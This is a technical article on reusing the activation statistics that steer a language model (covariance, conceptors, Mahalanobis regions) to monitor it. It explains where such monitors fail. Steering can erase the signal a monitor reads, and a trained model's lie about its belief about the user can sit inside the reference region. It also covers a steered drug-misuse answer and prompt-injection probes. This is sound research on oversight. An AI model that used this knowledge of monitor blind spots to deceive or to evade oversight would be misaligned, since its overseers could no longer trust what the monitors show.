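# Using the same activation statistics to steer a language model and to monitor it

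## Activations, covariance, steering and monitoring

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Activation monitoring reads the same numbers and raises an alarm when they look wrong. For both, a developer often starts by collecting examples of acceptable or wanted behavior, recording the model's activations on them, and computing their mean and covariance matrix, which together describe the region where the activations usually fall. A steering method can then push the activations into that region or keep them there. Can a developer also use the same mean and covariance matrix to detect when something is wrong?

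If the activation statistics used to steer a model can also detect misbehavior, anyone who has fitted a steering method can build a monitor with little extra work. Otherwise, the model could misbehave while its activations stay well inside the target region, and the monitor would not detect it.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activation. Most steering and monitoring work reads the residual stream, which *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward an organization's values, defines as the running representation that each layer reads from and writes to. The model uses this stream to pick its next token, so editing the stream changes what the model writes.

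A 500-token reply from a model with 60 layers yields 30,000 such vectors, so computing a mean requires choosing which ones to include. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of each prompt, layer by layer, for its steering method. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studies the persona a chatbot adopts by default, averages over all the tokens of a response.

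The token position used to fit the statistics matters because activation scale can differ greatly between positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations", outliers that often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude and recur across models and prompts. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they appear in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. The first token of an ordinary prompt could therefore look like an extreme outlier when measured against statistics fitted at the last token.

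### Mean, covariance and distance

The reference set is the set of examples whose activations are used to compute the mean and covariance. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Each reference example would be a dot on a graph, and a few hundred examples would make a cloud. The mean, μ, is the center of the cloud. The covariance matrix, Σ, contains the horizontal spread, the vertical spread, and a number for how strongly the two coordinates rise and fall together. When this number is large, the cloud is a narrow, tilted ellipse.

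The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the mean in units of the cloud's own spread:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ does the rescaling. A step along the length of the ellipse adds much less to the distance than an equal step across its width, because the reference examples vary more along the length.

In a two-dimensional example, the mean is (0, 0), each coordinate has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 units from the mean in straight-line distance, and each of their coordinates is two standard deviations out. For this Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36. That gives 4.4 for (2, 2) and 40 for (2, −2), so the distances are 2.1 and 6.3. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), about 11% of reference examples have a larger Mahalanobis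 distance than (2, 2), and about two in a billion have a larger one than (2, −2). A check on one coordinate at a time would miss (2, −2), because neither value is remarkable alone even though the combination almost never occurs.

The arithmetic is the same with thousands of coordinates, but the distances are no longer intuitive. The squared distance of a typical Gaussian example from the mean is about equal to the number of coordinates, so in 3,600 dimensions an ordinary activation lies about 60 units from the mean. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 50 to 100. A raw distance is informative only when compared with the distances of other acceptable examples.

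The matrix also becomes hard to estimate. With 3,600 coordinates, it has about 6.5 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. One remedy is shrinkage, which adds a constant to the diagonal or blends the matrix with a simpler one. Vogels and colleagues instead project the activations onto a smaller set of directions in which the data vary most.

### Steering along a direction, steering into a region

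The simplest kind of steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the vector v is the mean activation on examples that show some behavior minus the mean on examples that lack it, and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then process the shifted activation as they would any other.

This formula does not specify how strongly to steer, and Vogels and colleagues point out that a fixed α is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why strong steering fails. They assume that activations concentrate in a typical region on inputs the model handles well, and that the later layers can decode activations reliably only near that region. A moderate push changes a restaurant review from hostile to friendly. Under this assumption, a large push moves the activation out of the region, and the output degenerates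 into strings such as "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". Curves derived from the assumption fit the measured decline well. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes the same trade-off mathematically in a simplified transformer.

Some steering methods specify a region as well as a direction. The region is often an ellipsoid of all points within some Mahalanobis distance of the mean, and a method may cap the steering strength α to keep the activation inside it. Other methods multiply the activation by a conceptor, a matrix built from second-moment statistics that keeps high-variance directions and shrinks the rest.

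Lu and colleagues use a region with only one dimension. They compute an "Assistant Axis" by taking the mean activation of the model's default responses and subtracting the mean activation of responses in which it plays a character. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor along this axis. If an activation's projection onto the axis is below the floor, the method raises it to the floor, and it leaves other activations unchanged. They also plot the same projection turn by turn to see when a conversation drifts away from the default persona. They therefore use one axis for both steering and monitoring, though the monitoring measures only position along the axis and involves no covariance matrix.

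### Scores and alarms

A runtime monitor assigns a score to each case, such as a prompt or a whole conversation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations of the same kind as those in the training data scored above it. This 1% is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags, while recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. Given 1,000 acceptable conversations and 100 bad ones, a monitor that flags 10 acceptable and 45 bad has an FPR of 1% and a recall of 45%. The FPR depends on which acceptable cases it is measured on, so a monitor with an FPR of 1% on familiar conversations can have a much higher FPR on harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind.

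Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient but can also make it misleading. Suppose 5% of acceptable cases score above every bad case, and the other 95% score below every bad case. The AUROC is 0.95, but keeping the FPR at 1% requires a threshold higher than every bad case's score, so the recall is zero.

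Steering and monitoring would also need separate thresholds, even if they shared a mean and covariance. Activation capping sets its floor near the average position of an ordinary Assistant response, so roughly half of ordinary responses presumably fall below it. Steering with this floor caused no loss on the capability benchmarks that Lu and colleagues ran, but using it as an alarm threshold would give a false positive rate of around 50%.

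### One-class detectors and probes

The two ways to obtain a score from activations require different data. One is a one-class detector, which is fitted only to acceptable cases. Feng and colleagues fit a Gaussian to activations from safe conversations and use the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The simpler detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) keeps only the direction in which activations on safe prompts vary most and scores a new prompt by its angular deviation from the safe ones.

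A probe is a small classifier trained on activations labeled good or bad. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and training adjusts the weights until bad examples score high and good ones score low. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering.

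Feng and colleagues describe the task of a safety classifier trained on labels as "is this safe?" and that of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as "is this something I've seen before?" OOD data comes from a different distribution than the reference set, but isn't necessarily harmful. A one-class detector is useful because it needs no examples of failure, which are impossible to collect for failures nobody has foreseen. But the fit contains no information about which departures from normal matter.

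A probe has that information, but only for the distinctions present in its training examples, and it may learn the wrong one. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They found that text length and position in the conversation were enough to do well on the standard test, without any access to the model.

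A difference-of-means steering vector requires examples both with and without the behavior, so it contains the kind of information a probe uses. The mean and covariance of a steering region come only from examples of the wanted behavior. A monitor that reuses such a region is therefore a one-class detector and has the weaknesses of one.

### Unusual input, unusual state, unintended behavior

People may want a monitor to flag an input unlike those in the reference set, an internal state unlike those in the reference set, or behavior that the developer did not intend. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation measures only how unusual the internal state is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A large distance shows that the network's features for an image are far from those it produced in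 training, but it doesn't show whether the image came from a different source.

Researchers measure the state anyway because they hope it will help them predict or detect behavior. This hope goes back to work such as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposes finding the normal reason for some regularity in a model's predictions and testing whether that reason still applies to a new input. For example, a camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because a thief has tampered with the camera. Reasons are hard to measure, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, try several substitutes, including the mean and covariance of each layer's activations on trusted examples.

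Such a monitor is built for cases like one described by Feng and colleagues, in which an assistant calls outside software to manage a to-do list. In the training data these calls always succeed. Then one fails, and the assistant falsely tells the user that the task has been added. The error message is a new kind of input, and ideally the activations are far enough from the reference set for the monitor to detect the problem.

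But the three don't always occur together. If a classifier trained on photographs labels a cartoon cat "cat", and the cartoon's features land among those of photographed cats, only the input is unusual. A harmless request in Swahili is an unusual input for an assistant whose reference set is in English, and the state may well be unusual too, but the answer may be perfectly good. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that Qwen3-32B's default state in each of 30 non-English languages, including Spanish, fell below the English-calibrated floor for activation capping, generally by more in languages with less text on the web.

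Massive activations at the first token can be extreme relative to statistics from other positions, even when the prompt is ordinary and the model is working correctly. Strong steering can deliberately produce a similarly extreme activation on a routine prompt, and the output may be what the developer wanted.

Unintended behavior on its own is the hardest case for a monitor of this kind. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The paper describes a model trained to act on the belief that its user is female and to deny having that belief if asked. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, the model writes in its private reasoning that the user is female, then answers, "I don't have any information about your gender". The question is ordinary, and the answer is fluent and resembles what an honest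 assistant would write.

*Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023) argued for looking inside models because inputs and outputs may both appear ordinary while a model conceals a goal. But a covariance-based monitor can detect the concealment only if it moves the activations out of the reference region, which it may not do. Someone who collected a reference set from this same model without knowing about its trained habit could include such denials among the acceptable examples. The mean and covariance would then place the lie inside the region.

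## What the algebra shows: one matrix, two uses

Some steering methods use a matrix that already contains a distance score, which a developer can extract with one line of algebra. Others compute the distance from the target region each time they set the steering strength. Either way, the developer gets a monitoring score with little extra work. The algebra also limits where the monitor can read the activation and which settings it can share with the steering method.

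### From a conceptor to a distance

Conceptors come from research on recurrent neural networks, which feed their state at one time step into the next. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, observed that different input patterns drive such a network into different regions of its state space, and designed a filter for each region. Given a set of reference states x, the conceptor is the matrix C that minimizes

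average of ‖x − Cx‖² + λ‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of C's squared entries. The first term is smallest if C leaves every reference state unchanged, and the second is smallest if C turns everything into zero. The constant λ sets the balance. Jaeger defines it as the inverse square of an "aperture", because a larger aperture, like a wider camera lens, lets more through. The solution is

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

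Here I is the identity matrix and R is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the reference states. R is computed like the covariance matrix Σ but without subtracting the mean μ, so R = Σ + μμᵀ.

Since I equals (R + λI)(R + λI)⁻¹, subtracting C from it leaves

I − C = λ(R + λI)⁻¹

and therefore, for any state x,

xᵀ(I − C)x = λ · xᵀ(R + λI)⁻¹x

The right-hand side is λ times a squared Mahalanobis distance with two changes. The distance is measured from zero instead of the mean, with R in place of Σ, and shrinkage adds λ to the diagonal. The factor λ in front multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't change which states score higher. The left-hand side takes little compute because a steering method that multiplies the state by C already has Cx, and the score is the dot product of x with x − Cx, the part that C removes.

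Suppose the reference states vary a lot in the first coordinate, a little in the second and not at all in the third, so that R has 9, 0.25 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0.25, the diagonal of C is 0.973, 0.5 and 0. The state (3, 0, 0) is typical of the reference set, and its score is 9 × 0.027 = 0.243. The state (0, 0, 3) has the same length but points in a direction absent from the reference set, and its score is 9.

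Jaeger used both C and its complement to recognize patterns. In one test, the task was to identify which of nine men had recorded the same pair of Japanese vowels. Jaeger fed the recordings to a small random network and built a conceptor for each speaker from 30 of that speaker's recordings. For a new recording with network response z, zᵀCz was the positive evidence for the speaker whose conceptor was C. For the negative evidence, Jaeger pooled the conceptors of the other eight speakers, subtracted the result from I, and used that matrix in place of C to measure how poorly the recording fitted those speakers. In the refined version of the procedure, positive evidence alone misclassified an average of 8.4 of the 370 test recordings, negative evidence alone 5.9, and the two together 3.4.

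So the complement can carry useful information, at least for choosing among known speakers, which is a different task from detecting an unknown one. All nine scores come from the same z, so an unusually strong response raises them all together without changing their ranking. A monitor compares scores from different inputs with one fixed threshold, so the length of x matters. Doubling x quadruples both xᵀCx and xᵀ(I − C)x, which add up to ‖x‖². A developer can divide the score by ‖x‖², but the monitor will then miss activations that are unusual only in size.

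Jaeger also proposed, but had not tried, an "other" class, which is closer to a monitor. It uses the complement of all the known classes pooled together, which is the score derived above with every known speaker in the reference set. *Fast Classification Learning with Neural Networks and Conceptors for Speech Recognition* (2021) applies the same two kinds of evidence to speech and driving maneuvers, again to choose among known classes.

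### Reading before the intervention

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace an activation h with βCh, where β is a constant that sets the overall scale. With β = 1, this is what happens to the example:

| State | Score before steering | State after steering | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.243 | (2.92, 0, 0) | 0.230 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 1.5, 0) | 1.125 |
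| (0, 0, 3) | 9 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Steering erases the third state completely, so a monitor that reads the activation afterwards has nothing left to detect. The order of the scores has also partly reversed, and the most foreign state now has the lowest score. This follows from the form of C, which multiplies the state along each of R's principal directions by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Before steering, each direction counts toward the score with weight 1 − γ, which is largest where the reference set has no variation. After steering, the weight is γ²(1 − γ), which is never more than 0.148 and falls to zero as γ does. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the score ranks the states in the wrong order.

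A gentler edit removes only part of what the monitor measures. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, test a version that mixes the original activation with the filtered one, (1 − β)h + βCh. At β = 0.5, the state (0, 0, 3) becomes (0, 0, 1.5) and scores 2.25 instead of 9. A monitor could still use this score, but its threshold would have to change whenever someone changed β.

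The monitor should therefore read h before the steering method edits it. Earlier uses of conceptors already compare the state before and after filtering. Jaeger chooses an aperture by measuring "attenuation", the share of the signal's energy that the conceptor removes. Gade and Rodu (2023), in *Change Point Detection with Conceptors*, look for the moment when a time series, such as a recording from a rat's brain, starts to behave differently. They fit a conceptor to an early stretch of the series, run the network with the filter in place, and at each step compute the cosine of the angle between h and Ch, which is near 1 when the filter removes little.

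Gade and Rodu's cosine can also fail to detect a change. If a state lies exactly along one principal direction, C shortens it without turning it. For example, (0, 3, 0) becomes (0, 1.5, 0), which halves its length but leaves the cosine at 1. The score xᵀ(I − C)x for the same state is 4.5. Real states rarely lie exactly along one principal direction, and Gade and Rodu average over many random networks and use only relative changes, so the problem matters less for their work. But the quadratic score is the safer choice for a monitor that judges single activations.

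Methods often steer a language model at several layers and at every generated token, so an activation read "before the intervention" may already reflect steering. At the lowest steered layer, the activation before the edit is what the unsteered model would compute on the same text, because no earlier layer has changed. At higher steered layers, the activation already contains the effects of edits at lower layers, so a developer who wants the unsteered activation has to run the model a second time without steering. Even at the lowest layer, the text is partly a product of steering once the model has begun to answer.

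Postmus and Abreu point out that a developer can avoid the extra computation of conceptor steering by multiplying C into the weight matrices that are applied to the activation next. The unfiltered h is then still available to a monitor, but the model no longer computes Ch as a separate step, so a monitor that uses Ch has to compute it.

### The largest push that stays inside the region

In-Distribution Steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, adds αv to the activation, with the largest α that keeps the result inside the target region. They draw the region's edge at the 95th-percentile distance, meaning that 95% of the examples of the wanted behavior lie closer to the mean than this. Call that distance ε. The condition on α is

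(h + αv − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h + αv − μ) ≤ ε²

Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality in the single unknown α:

aα² + bα + c ≤ 0

a = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

b = 2vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

c = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ε²

As α grows, h + αv moves along a straight line through activation space. If the line passes through the ellipsoid, the quadratic has two roots, one where the line enters and one where it leaves. The largest allowed α is the second:

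α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If b² − 4ac is negative, the line misses the ellipsoid and no α satisfies the condition. Vogels and colleagues then use α = −b/2a, which moves the activation to the point on the line nearest the mean.

With μ = 0, the identity matrix for Σ, v = (1, 0) and a region of radius 2, the activation h = (−5, 1) gives the coefficients a = 1, b = −10 and c = 22, so α = 6.73. The steered activation is (1.73, 1), on the far edge of the circle. For h = (−5, 3), c is 30 and b² − 4ac is −20, so no real α reaches the region. The activation gets closest to the mean at α = 5, which produces (0, 3), still 1 unit outside the region.

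This leftover distance is a natural alarm. A prompt that needs steering usually has an activation far from the target region, since that is why it needs steering, so a monitor that used the full distance would raise an alarm on much of the method's ordinary work. In the example the full distances are 5.1 for the first activation and 5.8 for the second, which hardly separates them. Most of both distances is the 5 units along v that steering is there to correct. The leftover distances are 1 and 3. In general,

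leftover² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − (vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))² / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The first term is the full squared distance, and the second is the part that some push along v could remove. A large leftover means that the activation differs from the wanted examples in a way unrelated to the behavior being steered. The steering method already checks for this, because the leftover exceeds ε exactly when b² − 4ac is negative. In that case, the published method moves to the nearest point and continues generating text. A developer could add an alarm to that branch with one line of code.

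The threshold would need its own calibration. At most 5% of the examples used to fit the region can trigger this alarm, since the leftover is never larger than the full distance. But the model already behaves as wanted on those examples, and the method mostly acts on other prompts. The false positive rate that matters is the rate on harmless prompts that need steering, and ε does not bound it.

The leftover also doesn't change when an activation moves along v. Activations at (−500, 1) and (−5, 1) have the same leftover, even though the formula would push the first one much further. The size of α is therefore worth recording alongside the leftover. A negative α, such as the −3.27 that the formula gives for h = (5, 1), means that the activation had already gone past the region and the method pulled it back.

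A monitor that reads activations after this kind of steering has a different problem from the one with conceptors. Whenever the line meets the region, the largest allowed α places the activation exactly on the region's edge, so its distance afterwards is ε wherever it started. If the monitor used the same statistics, layer and threshold, every successfully steered activation would be exactly at the threshold, and which ones it flagged would depend on rounding errors. Only the activations that missed the region would still stand out.

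### How visible a steering edit is

The coefficient a = vᵀΣ⁻¹v also determines how easily someone can tell that steering took place. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained language models to report when an experimenter had added a vector to their activations. To explain why this should be learnable, they derive a signal-to-noise ratio for the edit:

visibility = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

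The visibility of an edit αv is its Mahalanobis length, or its size relative to how much activations ordinarily vary. If the variances along two coordinates are 9 and 0.25, an edit of length 1 has a visibility of 0.33 along the first and 2 along the second. An edit of a given length is least visible along the direction in which ordinary activations vary most.

For a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives a recall of about 9% at a visibility of 1, 37% at 2, and 95% at 4. Small changes in steering strength can therefore take an edit from rarely detected to usually detected. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found a similarly steep rise in Gemma 2 9B, where detection went from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

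These figures hold for the best possible detector under strong assumptions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa assume that activations are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the prompt and a covariance that neither the prompt nor steering changes. They also assume that the detector can subtract the prompt's own mean, μ, and that its designer knows v. The optimal score is then vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), a weighted sum of coordinates designed to detect that one edit.

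A monitor built from a reference set usually meets neither of the last two conditions. It uses one mean for all prompts, so its covariance matrix includes the differences between prompts as well as the variation around each, and this larger covariance makes the same edit harder to detect. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance also doesn't use v. It adds up deviations in every direction, so harmless deviations can hide a small edit, and this problem grows with the number of coordinates.

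The trained models seem closer to the detector aimed at known edits. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested them on steering vectors computed by methods not used in training, all rescaled to the same length. Detection depended on how closely the new vector's direction matched the training vectors, and was essentially zero for random directions. A random direction has components along many low-variance directions, so its Mahalanobis length should be large, and a good covariance-based monitor should flag it. The comparison isn't clean, because the training data included random vectors that the models had to learn to ignore. Still, success at recognizing familiar edits is poor evidence that a general distance score would catch unfamiliar ones.

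### Zero, sign and the unwanted pole

The conceptor score measures distance from zero, and an ordinary activation may be nowhere near zero. Suppose that the first coordinate of the reference activations has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. The second moment is then 10² + 1 = 101. Ignoring shrinkage, the uncentered squared distance is x²/101 and the centered one is (x − 10)²:

| Activation | Uncentered squared distance | Centered squared distance |
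|---|---|---|
| 10 (the mean) | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −10 | 0.99 | 400 |

The uncentered score rates an activation of zero as more normal than the mean, even though zero is ten standard deviations from the mean. Because x appears squared, x and −x also get the same score. If the two ends of a direction correspond to honesty and dishonesty, or to compliance and refusal, the score does not distinguish them.

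A developer can easily fix this by storing μ along with R, recovering the covariance as Σ = R − μμᵀ, and using the centered distance. Centering improved the conceptor steering of Postmus and Abreu only slightly, so someone interested only in steering has little reason to store the mean. But a monitor that reuses R without μ cannot distinguish an activation from its negative.

Subtracting the mean doesn't help if the reference set contains both the wanted behavior and its opposite. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately build their conceptors from both, pooling activations from positive and negative sentences for sentiment, and from depressive and healthy language for depression. They want a matrix that represents the whole concept, and pooling achieves that. On the Gemma models, the ten strongest directions of the pooled sentiment activations capture at least 95% of the difference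 between the two poles, compared with about 10% for the ten strongest directions of either pole alone.

This region is wrong for a monitor because the unwanted pole lies inside it. Suppose that half the reference examples come from each pole and that the two means differ by v. The pooled covariance is then the within-pole covariance plus ¼vvᵀ. Measured by the pooled covariance, the squared distance from the pooled mean to the mean of either pole is s/(4 + s), where s is the squared distance between the two means measured by the within-pole covariance. This is always less than 1. Moving the poles apart also stretches the ellipsoid, so the mean of the developer's bad examples stays less than one unit from the center however far it is from the mean of the good ones.

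The 10% figure suggests that the two uses conflict. Most of the difference between the poles lies outside the strongest directions of a single pole. This would help a monitor fitted only to the wanted pole, because movement toward the other pole would register as unusual. But a conceptor fitted to the same examples would tend to suppress that difference, which someone steering along the concept wants to keep.

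### Directions that PCA drops

Vogels and colleagues measure distance only along the directions where the data vary most. They find these by principal component analysis (PCA) and keep enough of them to account for 40% of the variance. They fit the PCA to examples with and without the wanted behavior, so that the directions they keep will probably include the difference between the two. In their tests, steering worked best when they kept between 30% and 42% of the variance.

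The other 60% of the variance doesn't count toward the distance, so an activation can be arbitrarily extreme in a dropped direction and still have a distance of zero. The limit on α also ignores the dropped directions, but the steering step adds the whole vector αv, including any part of v that lies in them. A steered activation can therefore satisfy the condition and still be outside the region in the full space.

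How much this matters depends on which directions the important differences lie along. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) study steering using the assumption behind Mahalanobis-based detectors, that activations at equal Mahalanobis distance are equally likely. They also assume that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one axis of the ellipsoid, separates refusals from compliant answers. From these assumptions they prove that the difference between the mean activations points along that axis, which makes it the shortest route across the boundary. They note that the axis doesn't need to have large variance.

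PCA may discard the direction that separates good behavior from bad if the variance along it is small. Vogels and colleagues have some protection against this for the behavior they steer, because they include both good and bad examples of it in the PCA. They have no such protection for a failure missing from the examples, because it adds no variance that would lead PCA to keep the direction in which it would show up.

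Conceptors treat these directions in the opposite way. Where the reference set has no variance, C multiplies by 0 and the complement gives full weight, which is why (0, 0, 3) had the highest score in the first example. Two monitors fitted to the same reference set could therefore give the same activation the maximum score for its length and a score of zero.

### One matrix, two values of λ

Shrinkage limits the weight of low-variance directions in the Mahalanobis distance. Without shrinkage, the distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance r, so a deviation of five standard deviations contributes 25 however small r is. With shrinkage, the divisor is r + λ and the contribution becomes 25 · r/(r + λ). If the mean along the direction is zero, so that r is both its variance and its second moment, the fraction r/(r + λ) is also γ, the factor by which the conceptor multiplies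 the state in that direction. With the same λ, when steering reduces the state's component in a direction to 1% of its size, a deviation there contributes only 1% of what it would without shrinkage.

This is what a deviation of five standard deviations adds to the squared distance at different settings:

| Variance of the direction | λ = 0.01 (aperture 10) | λ = 0.25 (aperture 2) | λ = 100 (aperture 0.1) |
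|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.96 | 0.0025 |

In the right-hand column, an event that should almost never happen hardly changes the score unless it occurs in a high-variance direction. That column uses an aperture of 0.1, which Postmus and Abreu found best or close to best in all their steering experiments. Steering may need such strong suppression of everything outside the main directions, but a monitor with the same λ comes close to measuring only length. Jaeger shows that changing the aperture is equivalent to rescaling the data, so an aperture of 0.1 may suppress strongly in one model and mildly in another, depending on the scale of their activations.

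A large aperture causes the reverse problem. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compute conceptors from 200 sentences at an aperture of 10 and add up the factors γ to see how many directions each conceptor retains. The sum can't exceed 200, because 200 examples span at most 200 directions. On the two Gemma models, the averages across layers run from 196.4 to 198.3, so the conceptor leaves nearly every direction spanned by the examples almost unchanged. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates per activation, so the conceptor blocks more than 2,100 directions entirely. Used as a monitor, the complement of such a matrix mostly measures how much of an activation lies outside the span of those 200 sentences. A substantial part of the activation for a new, harmless sentence could easily lie outside that span.

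The best λ for steering depends on the text the model generates, while the best λ for monitoring depends on how accurately the reference set estimates the small variances. With too little shrinkage, the monitor divides by variances that are small only because the sample was small, so harmless activations get very high scores.

Jaeger offers two guides for setting the aperture. The first is to minimize attenuation, which Jaeger considers particularly suitable when the conceptor controls the network. The second is to find the aperture at which the size of C responds most strongly to a change of scale, which may suit conceptors that only classify states. In Jaeger's small networks of about a hundred units, the two guides mostly agreed, and where they differed the second gave a slightly smaller aperture. This is mild evidence that one setting can sometimes serve both control and classification.

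The developer doesn't have to find a compromise. R and μ are the expensive part, since they require running the model on the whole reference set, and both uses can share them. Computing a second matrix with another λ takes one more matrix inversion. Even someone who has kept only C can change the setting, because Jaeger gives a formula for converting between apertures. A factor γ at λ₁ becomes

γ / (γ + (λ₂/λ₁)(1 − γ))

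at λ₂. The conversion is exact on paper. On a computer it fails for factors so close to 0 or 1 that rounding has removed the difference, which makes it wiser to store R.

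## Steering experiments that also make a detection decision

A steering method often has to classify an activation before changing it. The method may check whether the activation is already inside the target region, below a minimum, or too far from the fitted examples for steering to make sense. A developer could log any of these decisions as an alarm. But researchers usually judge the decisions by the quality of the steered model's text, which doesn't establish how often the alarm would be right.

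### Regions fitted with a covariance matrix

In-Distribution Steering makes the decision most like a monitor's, because it compares a Mahalanobis distance with a cutoff. Vogels and colleagues tested it on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and seven datasets, including spam filtering, general-knowledge questions and multiple-choice questions about refusal and hallucination. Their main score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects. If a model behaves as wanted on 60% of questions and steering raises this to 80%, the score is 0.5. If steering lowers it to 30%, half the original rate, the score is −0.5.

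Vogels and colleagues compared four methods, and In-Distribution Steering had the best average rank, 1.67 on single-token answers and 1.39 on longer text. The next best average ranks were 1.93 and 2.39. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability. In-Distribution Steering had the third-lowest perplexity, averaging between 3.6 and 6.0 depending on the model. The method with the lowest perplexity, which adds the mean difference at a fixed strength of 1, averaged between 3.0 and 5.5.

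The runner-up, MERA, is a useful comparison because the version tested uses no covariance matrix. Like activation capping, it sets a floor along the steering vector. On a test of refusals in longer text, MERA got the worst possible score, −1.00, on two Llama models, with perplexities of 14 and 28. In-Distribution Steering scored 0.63 and 0.86 on the same models, with perplexities of 6.2 and 5.4. However, Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA's floor on a different task, the spam dataset, which may be why it failed. Adding a fixed vector did about as well as In-Distribution Steering on the refusal test and produced more fluent text.

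The main experiments give two hints that steering and monitoring need different settings, though they don't measure the cutoff's false positive rate or recall on new prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger distance cutoff slightly improved steering, but it makes a monitor miss more cases. Vogels and colleagues also use the steering vector as a classifier on the examples that produced it, and skip any layer where its F1 is below 0.7. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged cases that the classifier got right.) Steering got worse when they kept only the layers with the best detection, by requiring an F1 above about 0.8. They attribute this to intervening too rarely.

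A monitor that reused this region would also depend on the developer's choice of target. One published example steers Gemma-2-2B to answer a user who wants to get high on prescription amphetamines and asks which symptoms to describe to a doctor, and the steered model suggests some. The "in-distribution" activations in this example are those of a model that complies, so a monitor built on them would flag refusals instead of compliance.

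Conceptor steering makes no detection decision, since it multiplies every activation by the same matrix. Postmus and Abreu tested it in 2024 on small tasks, such as producing a word's opposite, using GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters. Conceptors reached 52% accuracy on opposites, 59% on English-to-French translation and 82% on capital cities, compared with 21%, 19% and 32% for adding the mean activation. Part of this lead came from a weak baseline, since mean-centering, a standard correction, raised the additive method's accuracy on capital cities from 32% to 64%.

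Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the newer Gemma models. They called a configuration degenerate if its outputs were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered model's, which usually meant repetitive, incoherent text. With the mean activation added, 58% of configurations were degenerate, compared with 13% for conceptors that mixed the filtered activation with the original. When the filtered activation fully replaced the original, the rate was 38%, higher than the 30% for a vector computed as the concept's mean activation minus the mean for random sentences. The stability of conceptors therefore depends on mixing in the original activation as well as on the matrix.

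The length test also doesn't use the conceptor. A simple experiment would check whether a high value of xᵀ(I − C)x predicts which outputs will degenerate. If it does, that would be some evidence that the steering matrix can monitor at least one kind of failure.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues connect the conceptor to detection in another way. For each layer, they average the factors γ by which the conceptor multiplies the principal directions, and they compare this average, the "quota", with the AUROC of a separate probe trained at that layer. The correlation across layers was as high as 0.96, but on a clinical depression dataset, where the probes were close to chance at every layer, it was only 0.15 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.07 for Qwen-2.5-3B. When a concept is detectable, a statistic computed for steering can therefore help a developer choose the layer for a probe trained on labeled data,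 but detection still requires the probe. The conceptors are poorly suited to detecting the unwanted pole because their reference set includes it.

### Discarding variation that other classes share

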